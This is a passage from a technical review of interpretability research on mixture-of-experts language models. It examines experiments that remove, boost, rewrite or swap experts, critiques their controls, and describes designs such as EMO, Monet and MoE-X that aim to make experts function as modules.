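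If the expert carries such a variable, it might be the subject's location, because the average gain was above 1 for facts about countries, administrative regions, headquarters and places of work, but close to zero for genres. However, each of these averages comes from only five to seven prompts, and the gain for continents was just 0.29. An interchange test could check this by taking the expert's contribution from a prompt about a place in Italy and inserting it into the prompt about Virginia State Route 33. If the expert carries the location, the model should now answer with somewhere in Italy. Lu and colleagues inserted contributions from other facts, but they measured only whether the original answer recovered, not whether the other fact's answer replaced it.

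## What happens when experts are removed, boosted or rewritten?

Researchers have removed experts, raised or lowered their weights, and rewritten their outputs. These interventions are simpler than interchange interventions, which researchers may not have run on single experts.

Researchers can remove an expert by setting its output to zero or by masking it so that the router can't select it. In the invented layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 run. Zeroing expert 1's output leaves expert 2's contribution unchanged, so the layer writes (−0.24, 0.96). Masking expert 1 brings in expert 3 and raises expert 2's weight from 0.24 to 0.67. Zeroing measures what the expert contributed, while masking measures how much worse the model does with the next-best expert in its place, which can be a much smaller difference.

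### Do routing statistics predict an expert's effect?

Developers often shrink MoE models by deleting experts, which is called pruning. They commonly use statistics, such as how often the router selects each expert, to choose which ones to delete. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether such statistics predict the damage from zeroing an expert at a particular token. It used four statistics: how often the router selects the expert, the size of the expert's activations, how much those activations vary, and the expert's average weight when selected. It tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model.

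For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position, they zeroed the active expert with the highest value of the statistic and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the active expert with the lowest value. If the statistic tracks importance, zeroing the highest-valued expert should raise the loss more, on average, than zeroing the lowest-valued one. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

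No statistic passed their test in any layer of any model. All values of d were below 0.23, and their signs varied from layer to layer. Engmann and colleagues then ranked the active experts by the weight the router gave them at that token. This ranking passed in only one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, with d = 0.231. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the higher-weighted expert would matter more on about 59% of tokens, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

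The contrast between these two results is weaker than it looks. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the variability of an expert's activations had a d of 0.222. Engmann and colleagues rejected this result because a second test, the Wilcoxon, gave p = 0.036. The result they accepted had a Wilcoxon p of 0.019, which is also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. They would have accepted both results with a Wilcoxon threshold of 0.05 and rejected both with the corrected thresholds. Both effects are small, although 200 positions are too few to rule out weak effects elsewhere.

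The router's weight for an expert is a poor guide to how much that expert changes the model's prediction, even though the layer multiplies the expert's output by that weight. In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher weights did move the residual stream further, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74, but how far an expert moved the stream was only weakly related to how much it changed the prediction.

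### Removing seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the highest-weighted. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 token positions.

| Layer | One removed | Two removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
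| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%, and a rise of 0.431 nats lowers it by about 35%. Even in layer 15, the increase is concentrated on a few tokens. The median rise there was below 0.02 nats, but on the worst 5% of tokens the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, which cuts the correct token's probability to about a fourteenth of its original value or less.

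Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning often works because almost any choice of experts is harmless in the earlier layers, whatever statistic the developer uses. They describe this as redundancy, but the experts within a layer may not be redundant with one another. Zeroing seven experts doesn't change the output of the eighth, which had the lowest weight, so the eighth can't have compensated for the others. Either the prediction depends little on what all the layer's experts do at that position, or other parts of the network make up for the loss. The audit changed only one position at a time, so attention could still bring in what the experts had computed at other positions. Pruning removes an expert at every position, so it could do more damage.

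The difference between contribution and effect also matters for the trigger-target test by Herbst and colleagues, who measured attribution without changing any expert. The layers they tested include layer 9, where zeroing the highest-weighted expert raises the loss by only 0.029 nats on average. An expert there could be the largest direct contributor to a word and still have little effect on whether the model predicts it.

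Their control is also less informative than it appears. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases. But OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so under an even load a randomly chosen expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the experts on prompts written for them. In their impact statement, Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations.

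### Removing families of experts

Even if single experts rarely matter much, groups of them might still form modules. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion total parameters and 128 routed experts per layer, eight of them active. They defined six families of 16 experts. Each family contained the experts that the router most favoured for one kind of text compared with the others. They fixed the families and their supposed roles before masking any of them.

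A family counted as a module if masking it did more damage to its own kind of text than masking 16 random experts did, and at most a third as much damage to any related kind of text as to its own. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, on text that Salomone and colleagues had not used to choose the families. The random limit is the average for random sets plus two standard deviations.

| Family | Own text | Random limit | Worst effect elsewhere | Passes on raw figures | Passes with error margins |
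|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | yes, barely | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | no | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | yes | no |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | no, barely | no |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | no | no |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Masking it raised perplexity on Arabic text about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. Masking any other family except the general one had a real effect on that family's own text, but the effect wasn't selective enough.

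Some conclusions also depended on what the researchers measured. Masking the code family didn't change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved, but it made the text of those problems much harder to predict. Masking the mathematics family seemed to affect mathematics selectively when the researchers measured the likelihood of correct solutions. But it reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and 11 on a general exam, though these had only 25 and 80 questions.

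The masking test may have missed real modules because of how it selects experts. Salomone and colleagues identify the experts in a family by number alone and apply the mask in every layer. For instance, the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86. If each family consists of the same 16 numbers throughout the model, it combines unrelated experts, because expert 30 in one layer has no connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately in each layer would be a fairer test. The researchers checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and recovered the expected separation between language experts and task experts, but that check compared routing patterns, so it doesn't show that the masking test can detect a module.

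### Removing the experts behind one fact

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts at a much finer scale. A model may answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and their method relies on this inconsistency. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B several hundred questions, such as which species people first associate with making stone tools, in up to 42 languages.

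For each question, they averaged each expert's routing weight over all the tokens of the question and answer, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language. They kept experts whose adjusted weights were reliably higher in the languages with correct answers, with a difference in medians above 0.01 for GLM-4.5-Air or 0.005 for Qwen3. These differences are large relative to an expert's average weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. They left out the first and last layers and experts that were among the most heavily used on many questions, and kept at most 25 experts per question. They then masked these experts together and asked the question again.

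| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of experts masked | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost, experts for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, experts for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became correct | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Some of the best evidence that small groups of experts matter for particular facts comes from removing experts from GLM-4.5-Air. Removing about 20 of its nearly 6,000 experts, identified for the question being asked, eliminated almost half of its correct answers. For 18% of questions, the model could no longer answer correctly in any language. Removing experts identified for another question did little more damage than removing random ones.

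The baselines don't rule out heavy use as an explanation for the gap. The method selects experts that the model uses unusually heavily on the question, and neither comparison set matches them on usage. A stricter control would mask equally heavily used experts that didn't differ between correct and incorrect answers. Engmann and colleagues found that routing weight is a poor predictor of the damage from removing an expert, so heavy use probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But they removed experts at one token position, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues masked about 20 experts throughout the question and answer.

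Masking was also noticeably less effective for facts that the model recalled correctly in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because it has more than one way to retrieve them. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the experts weren't enough to produce the answer on their own, since boosting them in all languages did not improve performance. They suggest that the experts depend on information from earlier layers that is missing when the model fails.

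### Boosting experts

Other boosting experiments have had more success. *What Gets Activated* distinguishes *domain experts*, which the router selects often and with high confidence for one kind of text, from *driver experts*, whose routing scores strongly affect the output. To measure how much expert i belongs to domain D, the researchers use

Sᵢ(D) = (1 − Hᵢ(D)) · Aᵢ(D)

where Aᵢ(D) is how often the router selects the expert in that domain and Hᵢ(D) is a measure of the router's uncertainty when it does. They then multiplied the routing scores of each type of expert by about 1.2 or 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

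| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Domain experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Driver experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Domain experts lowered | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Driver experts lowered | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Router fine-tuned | 81.8 | 84.9 | 82.1 |

Raising the scores helped a little in every model, and lowering those of driver experts did the most harm. The same was true on a task of labelling emotions in dialogue. But the figures for raising domain and driver experts on mathematics are identical to four decimal places in all three models. The two sets can't be the same, because lowering them gives different results, so one row may be a copying error. The study also didn't test random experts for comparison, so it can't show that these experts matter more than others with similar weights. And multiplying a negative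 score by 1.2 lowers it, so the intervention may sometimes do the opposite of what the researchers intended.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* compared boosting experts linked to a personalised style with boosting the same number of random experts. Boosting the style-linked experts moved an ordinary model's predictions closer to those of its personalised version than boosting the random ones did.

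Athmaram and colleagues used stricter controls for the forced expert paths described earlier. They compared the religion path with paths made of other experts that the router selects equally often, and with paths made of experts whose outputs are equally large. The religion path made religious words 3.7 times as probable as the first kind of control did, and 6.6 times as probable as the second. On a separate list of religious words that they had not used to build the path, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5. So the effect depends on which experts are in the path, not only on how active they are.

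Yet a path's effect did not always match its name. Forcing the nature path made religious words more likely and words about nature slightly less likely. Forcing the law path raised the probability of religious words about as much as that of legal words, so measuring only legal words would have made the path look specific to law.

Boosting can also change how much the experts contribute in total. OLMoE doesn't rescale the weights of its selected experts to sum to one, and forcing an expert raised the total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. With that larger total, the path for clock times didn't increase the share of digits in OLMoE's output. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its normal level, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28. Boosting experiments on different models are therefore hard to compare unless researchers control the total weight.

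### Rewriting experts with one neuron

The most varied interventions are on very small models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used the models from their earlier work on routing. Each expert in these models is a single neuron, so its contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector:

E(x) = SiLU(a · x) b

Here, a is the direction the expert reads, b is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Such experts are called rank-1 experts.

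Applying the unembedding to b gives the words an expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. By Ternovtsii and Bilak's own count, only about 15% of their experts have top words from a single clear category, and about 65% are moderately polysemantic, although they call the experts monosemantic by construction. An expert with one neuron can write in only one direction, but that direction can have several meanings.

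They then masked one expert for each of four categories, on prompts where words from that category would be likely.

| Category | Change in probability, chosen expert | Change in probability, random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse words such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The first two results are large for a single neuron, but the random control is weak. Only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random expert is nearly always inactive, and masking an inactive expert changes nothing. A better control would mask another active expert. The experts for numbers and discourse words also had no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

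Zeroing an active expert can have a large effect on a particular prompt. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also replaced the output vector b of the expert for places. This lowered the probability of place names by 45.8%, about twice as much as masking the expert did, and had no effect on unrelated prompts. One possible reason is that masking lets the router choose a substitute, while a rewritten expert is still selected. The new vector may also have promoted other words, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily show that other experts compensate for a masked one.

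To boost an expert, they moved the token's position in the router's 64-dimensional space towards the vector c that represents the expert:

p′ = (p + λc) / ‖p + λc‖

With λ = 1, the expert for time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, and the effect was positive for 98% of them. The expert for places had a median effect of 56% over 39 prompts. In six other categories, gains ranged from 3% for social words to 71% for emotional words. These percentages depend heavily on how likely the words were initially. In one reported case, the probability of time words rose from 0.17 to 0.49.

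Moving p changes the scores of all 1,024 experts in the layer, so the effect can't be attributed to the target expert alone. This became a problem when Ternovtsii and Bilak boosted two experts at once.

| Experts boosted | Each alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Time and places, same layer | +567%, +44% | +41%, +35% |
| Time and numbers, different layers | +567%, +19% | +513%, +18% |

Two experts in the same layer interfered strongly when boosted together, while two in different layers had nearly the same effects as when boosted separately. Ternovtsii and Bilak blame the interference on the method of boosting, not on an overlap in what the experts do. That is plausible, since adding two vectors to p moves it to a position near neither expert. But these are single examples, and the pair in different layers also involves another category with a much weaker effect.

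Similar steering worked with ordinary linear routers, so the effects don't depend on this unusual router, but they may depend on the experts' size. A typical OLMoE expert has about a thousand neurons, and these results are closer to existing findings on editing single neurons than to evidence about whole experts.

### When removing an expert changes nothing

Many of these experiments found little or no effect from removing an expert, which can happen for at least three reasons. The expert may be idle on the tested tokens, because the router doesn't select it or because it outputs almost nothing. It may be duplicated, meaning another component already supplies the same information and one copy is enough. Or the network may compensate, with another component changing its behaviour once the expert is gone. The table, in which "backup" means the other component, shows how to tell these cases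 apart.

| Test | Idle | Duplicated | Compensated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the expert's output on these tokens | close to zero | not zero | not zero |
| Remove the expert and its backup together | no more than removing the backup | large effect | large effect |
| Remove the expert but hold the backup's output at its original value | no effect | no effect | large effect |

Checking for idle experts takes little work, because the routing record shows when each expert runs. Removing several experts together is also common, but it can't distinguish duplication from compensation, and it finds a backup only if that backup is among the experts removed. When Ternovtsii and Bilak masked the expert for time together with up to 99 of its neighbours in the router's space, the probability of time words fell about as much as when they masked that expert alone, so those neighbours don't account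 for the probability that remained.

In Command A+, masking up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across all kinds of text lowered the score on a general exam by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by contrast, nearly collapsed when researchers suppressed its "standing committee" in a single layer. The two experiments used different models, tests and ways of choosing experts, so heavy use across subjects doesn't reliably show whether an expert is essential.

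Another way to look for duplicates is to swap one expert for another. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned router with random choices, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. They take this to mean that the experts in such a layer are only weakly differentiated. But the same result would occur if the layer's experts had distinct functions that mattered little for these tasks. Removing all of the layer's routed experts would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy again fell by only about a point, the random-routing result would provide little evidence about whether the experts are interchangeable.

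*HDA-MoE* (2026) reports a more local swap, in which an expert that narrowly missed selection replaces a selected one. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. This doesn't show that the two experts are duplicates, because most of the sum stays the same in such a swap. If an expert supplies 5% of the squared length of the output, replacing its contribution with an unrelated one of equal length, at right angles to everything else, still gives a similarity of 0.95.

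Comparing the outputs of all the experts in a layer gives more direct evidence of overlap. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) finds that in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective number of independent directions among these outputs is at most 63–65% of the number of experts. The overlap is therefore considerable, although it may be spread over many experts rather than confined to exact copies. There can also be redundancy inside an expert. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the internal channels in some experts carry negligible information, which removing the whole expert can't reveal.

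*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* has the best test so far of whether later routers compensate when experts are replaced. The researchers replaced active experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers, once with later layers free to choose different experts and once with the original choices fixed. If later routers usually compensated, fixing their choices should have made the effects larger. Instead, the average size of the effects fell slightly, to 91% and 93% of their size with free routing.

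Rerouting therefore doesn't seem to hide most of an expert's effect in these models, though the averages could hide exceptions in individual cases. Attention and the outputs of later experts could still compensate in both conditions. Experts also interact, since adding up the effects of single replacements identified only 69% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma4.

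Bandarkar and colleagues suspect rerouting for a different reason. After masking, wrong answers became correct at a rate of 3–4%, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. They suggest that the model found another route to these answers, and that rerouting may also protect many correct answers from masking. Repeating the experiment with the other routing choices fixed would test this.

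Athmaram and colleagues found that removing a single naturally chosen expert had no special effect, and they suggest that compensation may explain this. The choice of measure could also explain it. For clock times, the model gave the expected tokens a probability of 99.98% before the expert was removed, so it could have lost information without that probability changing much. A measure based on logits would be more sensitive.

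### From removal to interchange

These experiments show that an expert or group of experts affects certain words or answers, and the better experiments also show that other experts don't have the same effect. None of them meets the interchange standard from the previous section, which requires taking an expert's contribution from another input and predicting how the answer should change.

Zeroing can also put a network in a state that never occurs naturally, a problem that using values from another input would avoid. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for replacing neurons' activations with those from an alternative input. An expert's contribution could be replaced in the same way, subject to the routing choices described earlier.

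An interchange would add fairly little for rank-1 experts. Each expert's contribution is always a multiple of the same vector, so a swap can only change its strength. An interchange could reveal more for ordinary experts, because they can output different vectors on different inputs, and these might represent different values of a variable.

Researchers could turn the cross-lingual experiment into an interchange test with little change. They could take the identified experts' contributions from a language where the model answers correctly and insert them in a language where it fails. If those experts carry the fact, the wrong answer should become correct. Contributions from a different question should instead push the model towards that question's answer. Boosting the experts didn't test this, because they still received their input from the language where the model had failed.

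## Can sparse models be built so that their parts are functional modules?

Training a model to predict text and spread the load evenly across experts doesn't require each expert to have a distinct function, so it isn't very surprising that few seem to have one. One view is that sparsity helps interpretability only when training or design ties the sparse parts to particular functions. Wang, Bhagia and Min, who trained the EMO model mentioned in the first section, argue that a model has to learn modularity during training, because choosing experts better afterwards can't make up for its absence.

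Researchers have tried to tie sparsity to function in several ways. EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Monet has hundreds of thousands of experts per layer, so that each can be narrow. MoE-X keeps most of the neurons inside its experts inactive. Weight-sparse transformers have no experts, and most of their weights are zero.

### One pool of experts per document

In a standard MoE model, the router selects experts for each token independently. EMO restricts this selection during training. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasoned that a document usually stays within one domain, so document boundaries provide some information about domains without labeled text.

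The router first computes its usual softmax probabilities pₜ for every token t. The pool D for a document with T tokens consists of the d experts with the highest average probability:

D = Top-d( (1/T) Σₜ pₜ )

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to sum to one:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), where i is in D and the sum runs over D

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest p̂ₜ. In this invented example, a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool size is two and each token uses one expert.

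| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 | – | pool: 1 and 2 |

Token C would normally go to expert 4, but that expert isn't in the pool, so the token goes to expert 1 with a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Expert 4 isn't trained on this document. Over many documents, experts that are useful for the same kind of text should end up in the same pools.

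Balancing the load within small batches conflicts with the shared pool and made training unstable, so EMO balances it over the whole batch.

The second choice was to vary the pool size. A test model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam when it used 32 experts, but 33.6% when it used all 128. Training with a pool size drawn at random for each document, from eight up to the full number of routed experts, raised these scores to 37.0% and 38.1%.

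### How much of the model does a domain need?

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. They then divided MMLU into domains such as physics and law. For each domain, they ranked the experts in every layer by their average routing probability on a small set of questions and deleted all but the highest-ranked.

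The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on MMLU. The middle column shows a standard model that was trained with document pools only during a final phase of 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | EMO | Pools in final phase only | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 (25%) | 1.4 | 3.5 | about 10 |
| 16 of 128 (12.5%) | 2.9 | 6.9 | about 15 |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and the full standard model scores 42.4%, so a loss of 15 points leaves the model barely better than guessing. EMO's score also fell towards chance when the researchers kept random experts, so its experts are not simply interchangeable. A single question with a few worked examples was enough to identify a good set of experts. A selection method that needed more computation helped the standard model when the researchers kept many experts, but didn't prevent the sharp decline when they kept few.

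The middle column shows that using document pools in about the last 5% of training provided roughly two thirds to three quarters of EMO's advantage over the standard model. This result may matter most in practice, because developers might be able to make an existing MoE model more modular without training a new one from the start.

These averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which covers miscellaneous subjects. Small sets of EMO's experts did worse in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min interpret this as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since no small group of experts should be enough for a mixture of subjects. That is reasonable, but the averages then cover only the domains where the method should work.

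EMO's routing also follows topics more closely than the standard model's. The researchers clustered tokens by their routing probabilities and had a language model label the clusters. The standard model's clusters got labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's got labels such as "health, medical & wellness". Some of this follows from the training rule, which makes tokens in the same document use similar experts, so a comparison across documents is more informative. Across 24 human-defined domains, two domains' average expert use usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model, but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

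### Why this is evidence for groups but not for single experts

Deleting three quarters of the experts is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than labels or routing statistics. If the model still answers physics questions, the remaining group contains nearly everything the routed experts contribute to physics. The group then has a function that a person can name, and it can perform that function without the other experts.

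The result doesn't extend to the individual experts in the group. EMO's training rule determines which experts a document can use, but not how they divide its tokens. A physics group could pass the deletion test whether its experts specialise in subtopics, in types of word or in nothing recognisable, and even if some of them contribute nothing.

The experts also can't each belong to only one domain. Every layer has 128 experts, and 32 are kept for each of the 16 MMLU domains. That makes 512 places, so an expert belongs to four groups on average. An expert in the physics group may perform one function that is also useful for chemistry and engineering, or it may perform a different function in each domain.

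Even for groups, the test shows only that the experts kept are sufficient for a domain such as physics. A module must also serve only that domain. To check this, researchers would have to delete the physics experts and test the other domains, as Salomone and colleagues did for the expert families in Command A+. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, as a future use, switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in applications for children.

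In a small test of whether a group of experts can be updated separately, they fine-tuned a group of 32 on its own and put it back in the full model. The full model improved but didn't do as well as the group alone, so the other experts still seem to affect the result.

### A quarter of a million experts

If experts perform unrelated functions because there are too few of them, one remedy is to use far more, but memory is the main obstacle. PEER, a 2024 design, gave each expert a single neuron with its own weights, like the rank-1 experts described earlier. At a typical width, a million such experts would need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer.

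Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, avoided this by assembling experts from shared halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here Uᵢ and bᵢ turn the token's vector into a few hidden neurons (16 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters), σ is the activation function, and Vⱼ and cⱼ produce the output. Pairing each of the 512 first halves with each of the 512 second halves makes 262,144 experts. The router scores first and second halves separately and multiplies their weights to get each expert's weight. An additional training loss encourages the router to choose one half of each kind with high confidence. A second version splits experts into left and right halves instead and generally scores higher on benchmarks.

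Park and colleagues counted an expert as specialized in a domain if its routing probability was at least twice as high there as in any other domain. Across 14 MMLU domains, an average of 2.2% of experts per domain met this criterion. None of OLMoE's experts met it for any domain.

Deleting a domain's experts lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points in that domain and 0.2 points in the others. The drop was largest in chemistry (5.5 points) and only 0.8 points in law. This is good evidence that the deletions were selective, but they removed only part of the targeted knowledge. Monet models of this size score about 35% on MMLU, ten points above guessing, so a 2.7-point drop is about a quarter of that margin.

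The effects were larger in a model trained on code. Park and colleagues deleted the experts for one programming language at a time and measured the share of problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts.

| Experts deleted | Change for that language | Average change for five others |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
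| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

In the published examples, after the Python experts were deleted, the model responded to one Python function with a shell script and to another with something close to C. These experts may therefore be important for continuing in Python, and the model might still be able to solve the problems without them. Testing it on the same problems in another language would help show whether it can.

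Removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxicity also lowered the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, from 93% to 77%, without changing average benchmark performance.

Monet's interventions, like EMO's, are on groups of experts, and its groups are very large. The biology group has 39,551 experts, counted over six sets of layers that share their routing. The evidence for single experts consists of examples, such as one expert that responds to "Bay" in place names and another that responds to it in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the accuracy of their automatic descriptions of experts.

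The experts also can't be fully separate, because each half belongs to 512 of them. A researcher can switch off one expert but can't rewrite its weights without changing hundreds of others.

### Sparse neurons inside the experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, 2025) aimed for interpretable neurons rather than interpretable experts. They began with small dense language models trained on written records of chess games, where the board position provides known concepts. Neurons were easier to match to these concepts when the feed-forward layer was wider, and usually when fewer of its neurons were active.

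An MoE layer can be rewritten as a layer of this kind. If zⱼ is the hidden activation of expert j, gⱼ its router weight and Wⱼ its output matrix, then

y = Σⱼ gⱼWⱼzⱼ = Wz, where W = [W₁, W₂, …] and z = (g₁z₁, g₂z₂, …)

A mixture-of-experts layer is a single wide layer in which every neuron in an unselected expert has the value zero. However, nearly all the neurons in the selected experts are active. MoE-X, the design Yang and colleagues propose, switches many of them off by using ReLU in the experts. In their chess model, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

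MoE-X also has an unusual router, which selects the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's input weights as random draws from normal distributions. The input to a neuron is then also normally distributed, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the router can calculate cheaply from x, and the expected share of active neurons is

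P(active) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two experts have 2,048 neurons each. If μ/σ is −1 for the first and −2 for the second, the router expects 325 and 47 active neurons, and it prefers the second. Training can also change an expert's weights to make it sparser on tokens where it is useful. But having few active neurons is not a job, so this ties routing to function only indirectly.

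Yang and colleagues measured interpretability on chess in two ways. Coverage takes the best F1 score any neuron achieves for each board property and averages these scores. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board state.

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
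| Standard MoE with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard MoE with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |

Most of MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction over a standard MoE model comes from ReLU, and the router adds little. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that sparser activations usually help.

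The MoE models have 16,384 neurons (eight experts with 2,048 each) and the dense model has 4,096, so a search for the best neuron has four times as many candidates in the MoE models. This is one of the problems discussed in the section on neurons. The comparison with the dense model avoids the other problem, because neurons in unselected experts count as zero, so each neuron is scored on all the tokens. MoE-X and the standard MoE model have the same number of neurons, and their coverage is almost the same.

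Yang and colleagues suggest, based on Monet's low scores, that its experts can't work independently because they share halves. However, they scored hidden activations, while the claims for Monet are about whole experts, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons, then use each description to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The smaller MoE-X model did about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. This evidence comes from probes and labels, so it shows what the neurons respond to but not what they cause.

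### Sparse connections instead of sparse routing

Gao and colleagues removed connections rather than limiting which experts run. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training.

Sparse routing determines which parts of a model run on a given token, but each neuron inside an ordinary expert still reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. With 2,048 coordinates, each neuron has at least 4,096 connections. In a weight-sparse model, the same parts are available for every token, but each connects to only a few others. An analyst can therefore trace a computation from one part to the next, which a routing record doesn't allow.

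The researchers trained their models on Python code and looked for the circuits that perform 20 simple tasks. A circuit here is a small set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and the connections between them. To find each circuit, they learned a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while the model still performs the task, and froze every other node at its average value.

The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predict code equally well. Some of this reduction is automatic, because each node in a sparse model has fewer connections. But having fewer connections is also what makes the circuits readable. The intact models also depend on these circuits, since removing them severely harmed performance on the tasks.

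One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them.

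Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, much like the "open bracket" variable in the earlier invented example. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes this average to one coordinate of the residual stream. A second head tests whether the value is high enough to require two closing brackets.

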